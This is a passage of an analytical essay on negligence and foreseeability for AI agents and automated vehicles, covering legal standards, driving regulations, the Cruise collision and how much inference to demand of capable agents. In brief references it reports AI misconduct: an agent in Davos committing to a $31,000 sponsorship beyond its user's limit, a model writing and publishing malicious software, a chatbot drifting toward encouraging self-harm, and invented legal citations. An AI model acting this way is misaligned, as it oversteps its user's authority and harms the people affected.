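Abungu justifies this by pointing to what he calls abstraction choices. Developers choose to build systems that perform well but are difficult to interpret, and they choose to let them act alone. It would be unfair to let developers use the resulting unpredictability as a defense. A similar rule prevents people from using an emergency they caused as an excuse.

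Even if nobody can build an equally capable system that people can understand, the developer of an opaque system can still choose not to release it, or to release it for less dangerous tasks. A more serious limit on the proposal is that it helps only with duty. Even after a court accepts that some injury from a stove-controlling agent was foreseeable, the claimant must still identify a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have stopped the agent's mistake, such as preventing it from turning on a hob when nobody is in the kitchen.

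Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, sees less need to adjust the law. He analyses liability in economic terms and concludes that AI systems mostly resemble traditional products. According to Abungu, Herbosch thinks a court can find liability in negligence if a reasonable developer or user would have foreseen the category of harm. Abungu and Herbosch disagree mainly about whether courts will reach that result without a new rule for the duty stage. Abungu also cites Gabriel Weil, who wants judges to interpret foreseeability broadly when they ask whether the harm was closely enough connected to the breach. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, also cited by Abungu, think that courts could easily reach different conclusions about the same accident.

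Herbosch compares the difficulty of proving what caused an AI system's mistake with medical malpractice, where no one can be certain that proper treatment would have saved the patient. Courts already have ways of handling that uncertainty. His bolder suggestion is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American law makes a manufacturer strictly liable for such defects, however careful it was. If a chatbot missed a warning sign because its training data contained too few examples, the victim would not have to prove that the developer should have noticed the gap. But the victim would often struggle to prove that the gap caused the mistake, and developers would dispute how much data is adequate.

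### The "Reasonable Agent"

Yao proposes a more specific standard for developers. Despite its name, the "Reasonable Agent" standard doesn't make the agent a defendant. (How well the agent itself should reason is a separate matter.) It defines the developer's duty of care by four features that an agent should have:

- constraint verification, which means checking planned steps against the limits of the task
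- epistemic transparency, or making clear how far the user can rely on what the agent produces
- runtime grounding, which includes confirming with the user before departing from the agreed plan
- forensic logging, or keeping a record that a court can use afterwards

The second feature responds to cases like *Mata v. Avianca*, in which New York lawyers filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The opinions looked genuine, and the lawyers did not check them. The court faulted the lawyers, who also kept defending the citations after others questioned them.

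In the Davos case, checking constraints would not have been enough by itself, because nobody had stated the spending limit and the agent would have had to infer it first. Asking the user to confirm every large payment is a better safeguard, because the agent then doesn't need to work out how much the user is willing to spend. But each question takes up the user's attention, so the developer still needs some foresight to decide which steps are serious enough to justify one.

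Yao would have courts use the log to find the point where an agent departed from what its user had authorised, and then choose the legal rule. If the user set the goal and the agent chose the means, as in Davos, the closest comparison is with the rules on independent contractors, which depend on who controlled the work. If an agent drifted away from any plan the user had endorsed, the comparison is with an employee who abandons the job for their own purposes, for which the employer usually does not have to pay. The victim would then bring a product liability claim against the developer. Yao applies this second comparison to a scenario based partly on the *Garcia* filings, in which a companion chatbot moves towards encouraging self-harm without any instruction to do so.

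Logs should be very useful when an agent considered a danger and dismissed it, as Mythos 5 did, but they will be less useful when the danger never came up. A court that read every line the Davos agent wrote would still have to decide whether the agent should have thought about money.

### Defective software in the European Union

European claimants will soon be able to avoid some of these arguments. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems. A manufacturer is liable if a defective product causes death, injury or certain other damage, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. Injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health, which could matter in cases about chatbots.

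A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after release. So if a chatbot missed signs of danger, the claimant need not show what the developer foresaw. But the court still has to decide which signs people are entitled to expect a chatbot to recognise, and this raises much of the same difficulty about missed inferences.

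The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Organisations like those that Claude and Gemini entered could not use these rules, because only natural persons can claim under the directive. They would have to rely on national law, which usually requires fault.

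In most member states, manufacturers keep one defence that depends on what someone could have known. They can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the developer knew or had worked out. A developer could therefore be liable for missing an inference that nearly all its competitors also missed, if a specialist could have drawn it from the published research.

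## How driving rules specify what a machine should anticipate

Judges usually decide what a system should have inferred only after it has caused harm. For automated driving, regulators and engineers have specified some of this in advance, using distances in metres and times in tenths of a second.

### A car that cuts in

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. It has been in force since January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties, not including the United States. A system must not cause any "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collision. An annex gives guidance on what "preventable" means, based on how a competent and careful human driver would perform in a simulation.

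In the annex's first driver model, the driver can avoid a collision only by braking. When another car cuts in, the model works like this:

1. Cars wander a little within their lanes, so the driver ignores sideways movement until the other car's centre is 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow down.
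4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

The driver sees a danger only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below two seconds.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car at 40 km/h (invented speeds), so the gap closes at 5.56 metres a second. The gap shrinks by 6.4 metres before the brakes act, 2.9 metres while braking builds up, and another 0.7 metres before the speeds match. The driver therefore needs 10 metres to avoid a collision. If the other car is 11 metres ahead when it passes the 0.375-metre mark, the collision is preventable. If it is 8 metres ahead, the driver has barely begun to brake and hits it at a closing speed of about 18 km/h, so the collision counts as unpreventable. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 56 centimetres to the distance needed.

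The main text of the regulation has a separate formula. The system must avoid the collision if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and, when its front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking,

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

In the example this is 0.81 seconds, or 4.5 metres. If the other car is 1.8 metres wide and drifts across a 3.5-metre lane at one metre a second, this means a gap of about 8.8 metres at the 0.375-metre mark. The formula is therefore slightly stricter than the driver model, in which the driver needed 10 metres. Under the annex, systems are also expected to prevent some collisions that a human could not, and the regulation requires a system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. This resembles the superior knowledge rule for people with extra ability.

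*Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) criticised a similar European draft for measuring from the moment the other car is 30 centimetres into the lane. A system that tracked sideways speed and position could identify the manoeuvre much earlier. The annex's second driver model partly meets this objection. Its driver compares how long the other car will take to drift across with how long it will take to pass that car, and brakes gently if the two cars might collide. In the example, this driver would start to slow down if a car less than about 42 metres away began moving over.

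It is not clear that either model describes a competent human driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested both on 38 real near-crashes in which a car cut in. One model generally braked later than the real drivers did and crashed in three cases. The comparison favours the humans, because a near-crash is by definition a crash that somebody avoided. Even so, a manufacturer should not be able to call a collision unpreventable when an ordinary driver avoided it in the same situation.

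### Starting the clock at the surprise

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, compares its cars with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. Using such a model requires deciding when the driver's reaction time begins. In a laboratory, the experimenter can flash a light to mark the start, but on the road there is often no clear signal. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that Engström and colleagues proposed in 2022 to measure reaction time from the moment the evidence first becomes surprising, and to treat the response as a gradual build-up of such evidence.

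Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver thinks 2% of cars drifting towards the line are changing lanes. Each further tenth of a second of drift is three times as likely if the car is changing lanes as if it is only wandering. The driver's estimate rises to 36% after 0.3 seconds and 62% after 0.4. If the other car is indicating, so that the driver starts at 20%, the estimate reaches 69% after 0.2 seconds. The first UN driver model would wait for the 0.375-metre mark in both cases.

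This approach is closer to how people judge each other's inferences. A ball rolling into the road is surprising evidence to a careful driver even though nobody is in the way yet, so the driver's response time can be measured from a point before a child appears. But the result depends on what the driver expected beforehand. Traffic data can show what drivers usually expect, but someone still has to decide whether a careful driver should expect more trouble than that.

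### Assuming the worst, within limits

A car can also keep a safe distance without predicting what the car ahead will do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules developed at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

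d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by at most a during that time, and must then brake by at least b. The front car can brake by at most B. If these limits hold, the rear car can always stop in time.

With both cars at 60 km/h, and invented values of ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the formula gives a distance of 30 metres. The UN regulation requires 26.7 metres at that speed. Lowering B, the front car's assumed maximum braking, to 6 m/s² reduces the distance to 24 metres. So the formula replaces an inference about what the other driver will do with an assumption about what they might do, and that assumption determines how cautiously the car drives.

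RSS also allocates blame. In the cut-in example, the safe distance would be about 40 metres, so a driver who moves in 11 metres ahead has created the danger. The automated car must still brake to restore the distance. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets the rules as forbidding aggressive driving while permitting assertive driving. Without that permission, a car that had to guard against every possible manoeuvre might never join a busy road.

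IEEE 2846, a 2022 technical standard from the engineering body IEEE, lists the assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must consider, such as how fast other road users may travel, how hard they may brake or turn, and how long they may take to respond. It leaves developers and regulators to set the values. The list makes it harder for developers to forget an assumption, but they can still choose values that suit them.

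### "Careful and competent" in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a more general standard. Before authorising a vehicle to drive itself, the Secretary of State must be satisfied that it can do so safely and legally. In judging safety, the Secretary of State must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

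British courts already use nearly the same phrase for human drivers. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and the court considers both what the driver knew and what they could be expected to know.

The government published ten draft principles in June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The third is that vehicles should "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively". None of the ten specifies a reaction time or a distance. According to BIBA (2026), an insurance brokers' association, the consultation was to close on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to lay the final principles before Parliament next year.

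Some people who responded to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low for machines that never get tired. The government kept it partly because nobody had defined a higher one. That is a weak reason, since the consultation also found no clear definition of "careful and competent". The government's wish to match international rules is a better argument. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulation for fully automated driving in June 2026. The regulation uses the same standard. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed amendment to the regulation's guidance that would let manufacturers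 use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or both. Manufacturers would have to explain their choice, but they would still have some influence over whom their cars are compared with.

The British government also rejected a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, because there is too little data. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, by contrast, would rely on accident rates. If careful drivers had one serious crash every 10 million miles (an invented rate), a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without one before we could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe. Inspectors can test how a car responds to a hazard long before a fleet has driven that far.

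### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car. The taxi registered the collision between them and slowed slightly just before hitting the woman itself. She then fell mostly out of view of its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that her feet and lower legs stayed visible in the left-hand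 camera until the final stop. The system briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her.

A Cruise robotaxi misclassified a frontal impact with a pedestrian as a side collision and pulled over to clear the road. It also failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. It dragged her about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour, according to *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*.

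The taxi had been tracking a pedestrian directly ahead, something had hit it, and she had disappeared. Those facts were enough to suspect what had happened, even without a conclusion about the legs, and a human driver would put them together almost at once. The camera images resemble the photographs in *Rose*, the case about the optometrist, because both contained information that was not used properly. But the Cruise system had also tracked the woman until just before the impact, so its failure is closer to a missed inference than Rose's was.

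None of the standards described above governed that street, but one can apply them by analogy:

| Standard | Hitting the pedestrian | Driving on |
|---|---|---|
| First UN driver model | Probably unpreventable | Not covered |
| Waymo's reference driver | Depends on when the evidence became surprising | Not covered |
| RSS distance formula | Probably not the taxi's fault | Satisfied if the system thinks the road ahead is clear |
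| IEEE 2846 | Probably outside the assumptions | Not covered |
| Britain's draft principles | Depends on whether a careful driver would have slowed earlier | Falls short |

Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the first impact. The other car was only about one car length ahead, a distance that a taxi travelling at a hypothetical 30 km/h would cover in 0.6 seconds. The driver in the first UN model needs 1.15 seconds before starting to slow. However, that calculation measures time from when the other car hits the woman. A careful driver who sees someone on foot in the next lane, with a car heading towards her, may slow down before anybody is hit.

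Driving on after the collision is much harder to excuse. The RSS formula would not have prevented it, because the formula takes the positions of other road users as given, and a system that has lost track of a person cannot calculate a safe distance from her. The taxi plainly failed to meet the standard in the most useful rule, a sentence in the UN regulation that contains no numbers. Under that rule, a system must respond, for example by stopping, to any collision that requires a response under national traffic rules, if a competent and careful driver could be expected to recognise the collision.

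The taxi also didn't need to work out exactly what had happened, because it had stopped and could have stayed where it was. If blocking the lane would cost $500 and dragging someone would do $5 million of harm (both figures invented), then under the Hand formula, the taxi should stay put whenever the chance that someone is under it exceeds 1 in 10,000. The chance was far higher than that after an unexplained impact where a pedestrian had just been.

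### Where the numbers run out

Numerical rules work well for cut-ins because the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and the sideways speed of the car cutting in describe most of what matters. With ten values for each, there are 10,000 combinations, which a computer can easily simulate. The harm to avoid is a collision, physics determines how long it takes to avoid one, and there are plenty of human drivers to compare the system with. Braking is also usually safe when the system is unsure.

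Once the Cruise taxi had run someone over, it was in a situation that driving rules don't describe well. Pulling over is normally sensible after a minor collision, but here the person was under the car, and moving it made the injuries worse. Engineers can add a person under the car to the list of hazards only after they have thought of that possibility.

An AI agent with an open-ended task has even less to go on. The agent that agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship in Davos had no equivalent of the 0.375-metre mark to show when an email about meetings was becoming a contract. Agents can also do harm by publishing, deleting or promising things, and there is no large record of competent assistants handling the same request. Stopping halfway may also do damage, for instance if an agent has cancelled one booking but not yet made the next. Regulators could set numerical limits for recurring hazards,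 such as a payment above which an agent must ask for approval. For everything else they would need something like the UN rule on recognising collisions, and would have to specify whose ability to recognise hazards it refers to.

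## What reasonable inference would require of an AI agent that outreasons people

A rule that requires a system to recognise hazards must set a standard of ability. The standard could be the ability of a competent human, of other AI systems, of people and AI systems together, or of the system itself. The choice matters a great deal for an agent that reasons better than people.

A hypothetical building firm uses an AI agent to read the records of each house and report which inside walls the builders can safely knock down. The agent approves the removal of one wall in each of three houses, and all three ceilings fall. In the first house, the drawing showed a beam resting on the wall, which any competent builder would have noticed. In the second, the danger could be seen only by comparing the drawing with a letter in 400 pages of old planning records. Even a careful builder would not have read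 them all, but the agent had every page and could have made the connection within a minute. In the third, a previous owner had moved a support and left no record.

### The ability of a competent human

If the standard is a competent human, the agent was required to notice only the beam. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that the reasonable person is a useful guide for AI systems because they now work in areas where human behaviour has set the norm. Regulators have made a similar choice for automated driving. Courts have long experience with this standard, and people who deal with the agent know roughly what to expect of it.

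But it requires very little of an able system. *Ten Times Safer*, an article in the automated-driving newsletter Changing Lanes, notes that human driving caused more than 40,000 deaths on American roads in 2023, and cites Waymo's own report of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over more than 220 million driverless miles. If that figure is right, and the comparison is with average drivers, Waymo's cars could have ten times as many serious crashes as they do now and still have fewer than the average driver.

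The human measure is also no use when no human does the job. Nobody pays a surveyor to read 400 pages before a single wall is knocked down, so there is no practice among careful surveyors to compare the agent with.

### The ability of other AI systems

Courts compare doctors with other doctors, so they might compare the agent with other AI agents that check walls. If most of those agents would have found the letter, this one should have too.

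Diamantis (2025) objects in *Reasonable AI* that many activities have too few algorithms for a meaningful baseline. Even where there are many, they may all miss the same things. In the study of language models' judgments of reasonableness, nearly all 26 models gave the same period of notice for a landlord. If every agent on the market ignores planning records, judging them against one another would excuse them all, just as custom would have excused the owner of the tugs without radios.

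A court could use the best system on the market as the standard of comparison instead of a typical one, but then a developer could become negligent as soon as a competitor released a better model. Choi's *AI Malpractice* considers whether a professional standard of care should apply to AI developers. Courts would then compare developers with one another, which is easier than comparing systems because there are more developers and they can explain what they did.

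### The combined accident rate

Diamantis would compare the system with people and AI systems together. On his proposal, an algorithm is negligent if it causes injury more often than the average for everyone, human or AI, who does the same thing. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that people cause 2.0 accidents per million miles and AI systems cause 1.0. If AI systems drive a share s of all miles, the bar is

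2.0 × (1 − s) + 1.0 × s = 2.0 − s.

The bar is 1.9 accidents per million miles when AI systems drive 10% of the miles, and 1.1 when they drive 90%. A system that causes 1.5 therefore passes at first but fails once AI drives more than half of all miles, even though the system hasn't changed.

Diamantis wants the bar to move so that AI is held to a stricter standard as it improves. He also claims that this encourages firms to release "all and only algorithms that make us safer overall". That is true only if a new system replaces people and other AI systems in proportion to how much each of them drives. When AI drives 90% of the miles, for example, an average human driver who switches to the system that causes 1.5 accidents becomes 25% safer, even though the system causes well over the number of accidents the bar allows.

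The proposal's great practical advantage is that nobody has to work out what the system could have inferred, but this also means that it doesn't measure reasoning. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, an interviewer asked whether a firm would escape liability for a fatal malfunction if its cars caused fewer accidents than the baseline, and Diamantis said yes. A firm whose cars did worse than the baseline would have to pay for the accidents they caused, apparently including any that no one could have foreseen. In the building firm's case, he would treat the beam, the letter and the unrecorded support alike.

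A good average can also hide failures concentrated in particular cases. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns about "risk hot spots" and about software updates that introduce a serious fault after a good record. *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023) likewise finds that overall outcomes give only weak support for decisions about deploying vehicles soon. An agent might be excellent at spotting dangers in modern houses but miss nearly all of them in houses built before 1900, so its average could be fine even though the owners of old houses bore most of the risk.

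Accident rates are also harder to define outside driving, because the work of an agent that answers email, books travel and signs contracts has no unit comparable to miles driven.

### The agent's own ability

By analogy with the superior knowledge rule, whoever is responsible for an unusually able agent would have to make sure that the agent used its ability, with the ordinary human level as a minimum. The four measures then give these results for the fallen ceilings:

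| Measure | Beam on the drawing | Letter among 400 pages | Unrecorded support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent human | Fault | No fault | No fault |
| Other AI systems | Fault if most would notice | Fault if most would notice | No fault |
| Combined accident rate | Depends on all the agent's accidents | Depends on all the agent's accidents | Depends on all the agent's accidents |
| Own ability, with a human minimum | Fault | Fault | No fault |

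The bottom row seems the most sensible. The agent had the letter and could easily have used it, and it would be odd to excuse its failure to do so because a person would have needed a week.

In *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?*, Chagal-Feferkorn (2019) asks when the law should treat a decision-making algorithm as an ordinary product. In *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?*, Chagal-Feferkorn (2021) proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that takes account of how algorithms differ from people, including their strengths and weaknesses.

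For missed inferences, the most important of these strengths is processing capacity. A system that can examine more combinations of facts can foresee more dangers, so fewer accidents count as unforeseeable. If the law required an agent to use all of this capacity, foreseeability would hardly limit liability. The planning records contain 79,800 pairs of pages and about 10.6 million sets of three, and an agent could in principle look for a danger in every one. The law therefore has to limit how much of its capacity an agent must use.

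### The stopping rule for a machine

The stopping rule for the builder who wanted to knock down a wall can provide this limit. In that invented example, a missed danger cost $100,000, and she could stop after 46 minutes. If there was a danger, she had a 1% chance of missing it by stopping then.

Now give the same walls to an agent, and suppose that its running time costs c = $0.50 a minute, compared with her $2, and that it finds 63% of the remaining dangers every τ = 0.1 minute, compared with her ten minutes (the agent's figures are also invented). With p(L − B) still at $1,990, the best stopping time is

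t* = 0.1 × ln[1,990 / (0.5 × 0.1)] ≈ 1.06 minutes,

and the tolerated chance of a miss is 0.05/1,990, or about 0.0025%. That is about one danger in 40,000, compared with one in 100 for the builder.

It would be careless for this agent to accept the builder's error rate. The agent reaches that rate, a 1% chance of a miss, after 28 seconds. Stopping then would save 30 cents of computing but add about $20 to the average loss.

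This calculation assumes that the agent would find any danger if it ran for long enough. Suppose instead that only a share q of the dangers is discoverable by it at all. The best stopping time hardly changes, and the total chance of a miss becomes

(1 − q) + cτ/[p(L − B)].

If q is 95%, that is 5% plus 0.0025%. Out of 100,000 dangerous walls, the agent would wrongly clear 5,000 no matter how long it ran, and only two or three more because it stopped at a sensible time.

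So if an agent like this misses a danger within its reach, that is strong evidence of carelessness somewhere, whereas a person who misses one has often reasoned carefully. Suppose that 1% of the agent's runs stop after six seconds for no good reason. Among 100,000 dangers within its reach, the hasty runs miss about 368 and the other runs together miss two or three, so more than 99% of the misses are breaches of the standard. If 1% of builders likewise stopped after ten minutes, they would also miss about 368 out of 100,000 dangers, but the careful builders would miss about 995. Only 27% of the builders' misses would then be breaches.

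Missing any of the other 5,000 dangers is not a fault in the agent's reasoning, however bad the results. Whether the agent is at fault for missing a danger therefore depends almost entirely on which group the danger belongs to.

### Measuring what a system can infer

Mathematics should be the easiest place to test what a system can infer, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a test of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five AI models each had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A model had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none.

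Epoch AI also tried Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems, one of which dated from 1931. Those five solutions took more than $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the official test. One could therefore say that either two or five problems were within Astra's reach, depending on how much someone would spend.

The repeated attempts show how gradual the boundary is. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra solved problem 74, about colouring infinite graphs, in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271. Two of the six would have succeeded with a limit of $100 per attempt, and four would have succeeded with a limit of $200. Astra solved another problem in only one of three attempts. If each attempt at that problem has a one-in-three chance of success, three attempts give a 70%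 chance of a solution and twelve give 99%. But one success in three attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%.

Astra's failures are also hard to interpret. It failed on 56 of the other problems in two to five attempts each. If it had a one-in-five chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about half the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. So a dozen problems that Astra had failed on were solved within about two months, though some of the listed solutions were found without AI.

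The set-up may affect the results too. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the tool that showed the model its remaining budget used the prices of an older, cheaper model. When Astra had spent $300, the tool showed about $140 still available. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the scores afterwards but concede that the model might have behaved differently if the tool had shown the correct balance. On a different set of open conjectures, however, giving models a library of papers and the ability to delegate work made no difference to their accuracy.

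Prompting is another source of variation, since a skilled user may get results from a model that an ordinary customer wouldn't. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), which describes a related test, says its researchers hope to copy techniques that people used in recent AI discoveries, to see whether the models then do better. When an AI system first solved a problem in that test, a conjecture that the two mathematicians who proposed it had failed to solve, Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* congratulated two people, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price.

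So a court that wanted to judge a system by its own ability would have to specify the conditions for measuring that ability. The court could reasonably ask how likely the system was to draw the conclusion with the set-up, running time and number of attempts that care required for that job. Asking whether any run with any prompt could have found it would be unfair. Suppose the wall-checking agent finds a particular danger once in 500 runs on average. A claimant who ran it 1,000 times after the ceiling fell would have an 86% chance of at least one success to show the jury.

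Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* makes the related point that if people define reasonable driving only after a crash, every crash becomes evidence that the system should have been more careful. But a court can test an agent, unlike a doctor, by having it restarted a hundred times from the same records, without telling it about the accident, and counting how often it finds the danger. This works only if the developer has kept the same version of the model, so a duty to preserve it would be useful.

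### Good at proofs and bad at noticing

A system that can settle a problem from 1931 may still miss something obvious. Claude Mythos 5 could write and publish working malicious software, but it treated clocks showing the year 2026 as evidence that the internet was fake.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures whether a model can solve problems, not whether it can find them. They quote the mathematician Litt, who says that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma (a stepping stone in a proof) is often much harder than proving it. A model taking the test is given a precise statement to settle. The agent checking walls is not, and has to notice that a letter about somebody's new bathroom might bear on what is holding up the floor, much as the doctor had to think of a clot. A high score in mathematics is therefore poor evidence that an agent could have made this connection.

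The score can also be too low for practical purposes, because a model may have the right idea but run out of money while writing it in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another of Erdős's conjectures, its proof in ordinary language took 18 pages, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A decent reason to call an engineer would have been enough for the builders, who didn't need a proof that the wall was dangerous.

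It therefore makes sense to measure each ability separately, as section 289 of the Restatement already does for people. An agent with an enormous memory and poor judgment would have to use all of its memory and would still be held to an ordinary person's standard of judgment.

This combination is demanding, because an agent could be negligent for reasoning worse than a reasonable person would, and also for failing to use abilities that people lack. The complaint that the human minimum is hard on slow-witted people is much weaker for an agent, because developing one is a choice, and a developer whose agent can't read drawings properly doesn't have to sell it to builders.

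### The incentive to build a less able agent

If developers are liable for whatever their systems could have inferred but didn't, a more capable system brings more liability. Suppose two agents each inspect the same 1,000 dangerous walls (all the numbers here are invented). The better agent can find 950 of the dangers and the worse one can find 600, but careless set-up makes each miss 2% of the dangers it could find. The better agent then clears 69 dangerous walls, 19 of them through its developer's fault, while the worse one clears 412, 12 of them through its developer's fault. The better agent's developer would therefore owe more in damages, even though its agent does about one sixth as much harm.

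The human minimum removes most of this problem. Suppose a careful builder would find 900 of the dangers, including every one the worse agent can find, and the better agent can find all 900. The worse agent's developer now also answers for the 300 dangers that a builder would have found but the agent could not, for a total of 312.

A milder form of the bad incentive remains above the human level. Improving the better agent so that it could find 990 dangers would prevent about 39 collapses but make its developer liable for about one more. The developer could avoid that extra liability by correcting the careless set-up, which should be cheap when a minute of running time costs 50 cents. Customers also pay more for more capable agents. Strict liability would remove the bad incentive, since each developer would pay for all of its agent's misses, but it would make developers pay for the unrecorded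 support too.

A developer might also prefer not to find out what its system can do. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that the parties who could help foresee harmful AI behaviour, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to do so. A standard that depended only on abilities the developer knew about would make this worse. A better standard would count the abilities that reasonable testing would have revealed.

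### Inferring too much

A developer who fears liability for missed inferences may build an agent that reports every suspicion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 10,000 involves a person in danger, and that a detector flags 99% of those conversations and 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, 100 involve danger, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 harmless ones. The chance that a flag is right is therefore

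99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

Whether this is good enough depends on what the agent does next. If a chatbot asks 100 people whether they are all right and one of them is in danger, the other 99 have lost a few seconds. If it sends the police to all 100 homes, it will frighten 99 households and may put some of them in danger. So a weak inference can justify asking a question without justifying a drastic step, and an agent reasons badly if it treats a flag as knowledge that someone is in danger.

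If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, the chance that a conversation flagged by both is dangerous would rise to about 50%. Running the same model twice doesn't provide that independence, because it is likely to make the same mistake both times.

Repeated attempts cause trouble for a similar reason. In the Erdős test, one success in twelve attempts is enough because a computer can recognise the correct proof. There is no such checker for conclusions about walls, so somebody has to decide whether to believe each alarm. If each run has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, twelve runs have about an 11% chance of producing at least one.

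A wider search also turns up more coincidences, and the agent can check far more variables than an engineer's twenty. If one in every 300 unrelated pairs of pages looks suspicious, the agent will find 266 false leads among the 79,800 pairs for a single wall. It should therefore demand stronger evidence for a conclusion found by searching everything than for one it already had physical grounds to suspect. For an agent this powerful, reasonable care may depend more on knowing which of its conclusions to ignore than on finding more of them.

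### Can the agent be culpable?

An AI agent can't be a defendant, though it is convenient to speak of its fault. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, explain that American law treats such an agent as property, and they cite Idaho and Utah statutes that refuse AI legal personhood. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the common law of torts is for now the main law governing the riskiest AI development in the United States, and its defendants are people and companies.

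Moral blame raises different problems. An agent with the letter in its files and plenty of running time seems to have had the ability and opportunity that capacitarians require for blame. But Clarke's version of capacitarianism also requires the ordinary abilities of a responsible adult, and an agent that can cross-reference 400 pages may still be unable to appreciate why a falling ceiling matters to the people underneath. Philosophers who base blame on how much someone cares about others would need some evidence that the agent cares or fails to care about anything. Without that evidence, one can call the agent's reasoning faulty, but calling it culpable seems to go too far.

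The agent also doesn't choose most of the limits on its reasoning. If the building firm caps each check at ten seconds to save money, the agent will miss 19% of the dangers it could have found. On the earlier figures, the cap saves 45 cents a wall and adds about $376 to the average loss, so the firm is careless even if the agent uses its ten seconds perfectly. If a tool misreported an agent's budget, as one did in the Erdős test, and the agent paced its work badly as a result, the fault would lie with whoever supplied the tool.

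Even if the agent reasoned as well as it could, the developer may be at fault for dangers the agent could never have found. Suppose that more training would reduce the share of dangers the agent cannot find from 5% to 4%. Over 100,000 walls, of which 2% are dangerous, that would prevent 20 collapses and save about $2 million. If the training costs less than that, omitting it is negligent under the Hand formula.

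That leaves occasional lapses. Perhaps one run in 100 stops early, although the firm allowed enough time and the developer trained the agent well. Nobody could have foreseen which run it would be, but the developer can measure the lapse rate and add an automatic check on how long each run lasted. Some lapses will still remain that aren't worth preventing, and under negligence law the people in the house will bear the resulting losses.

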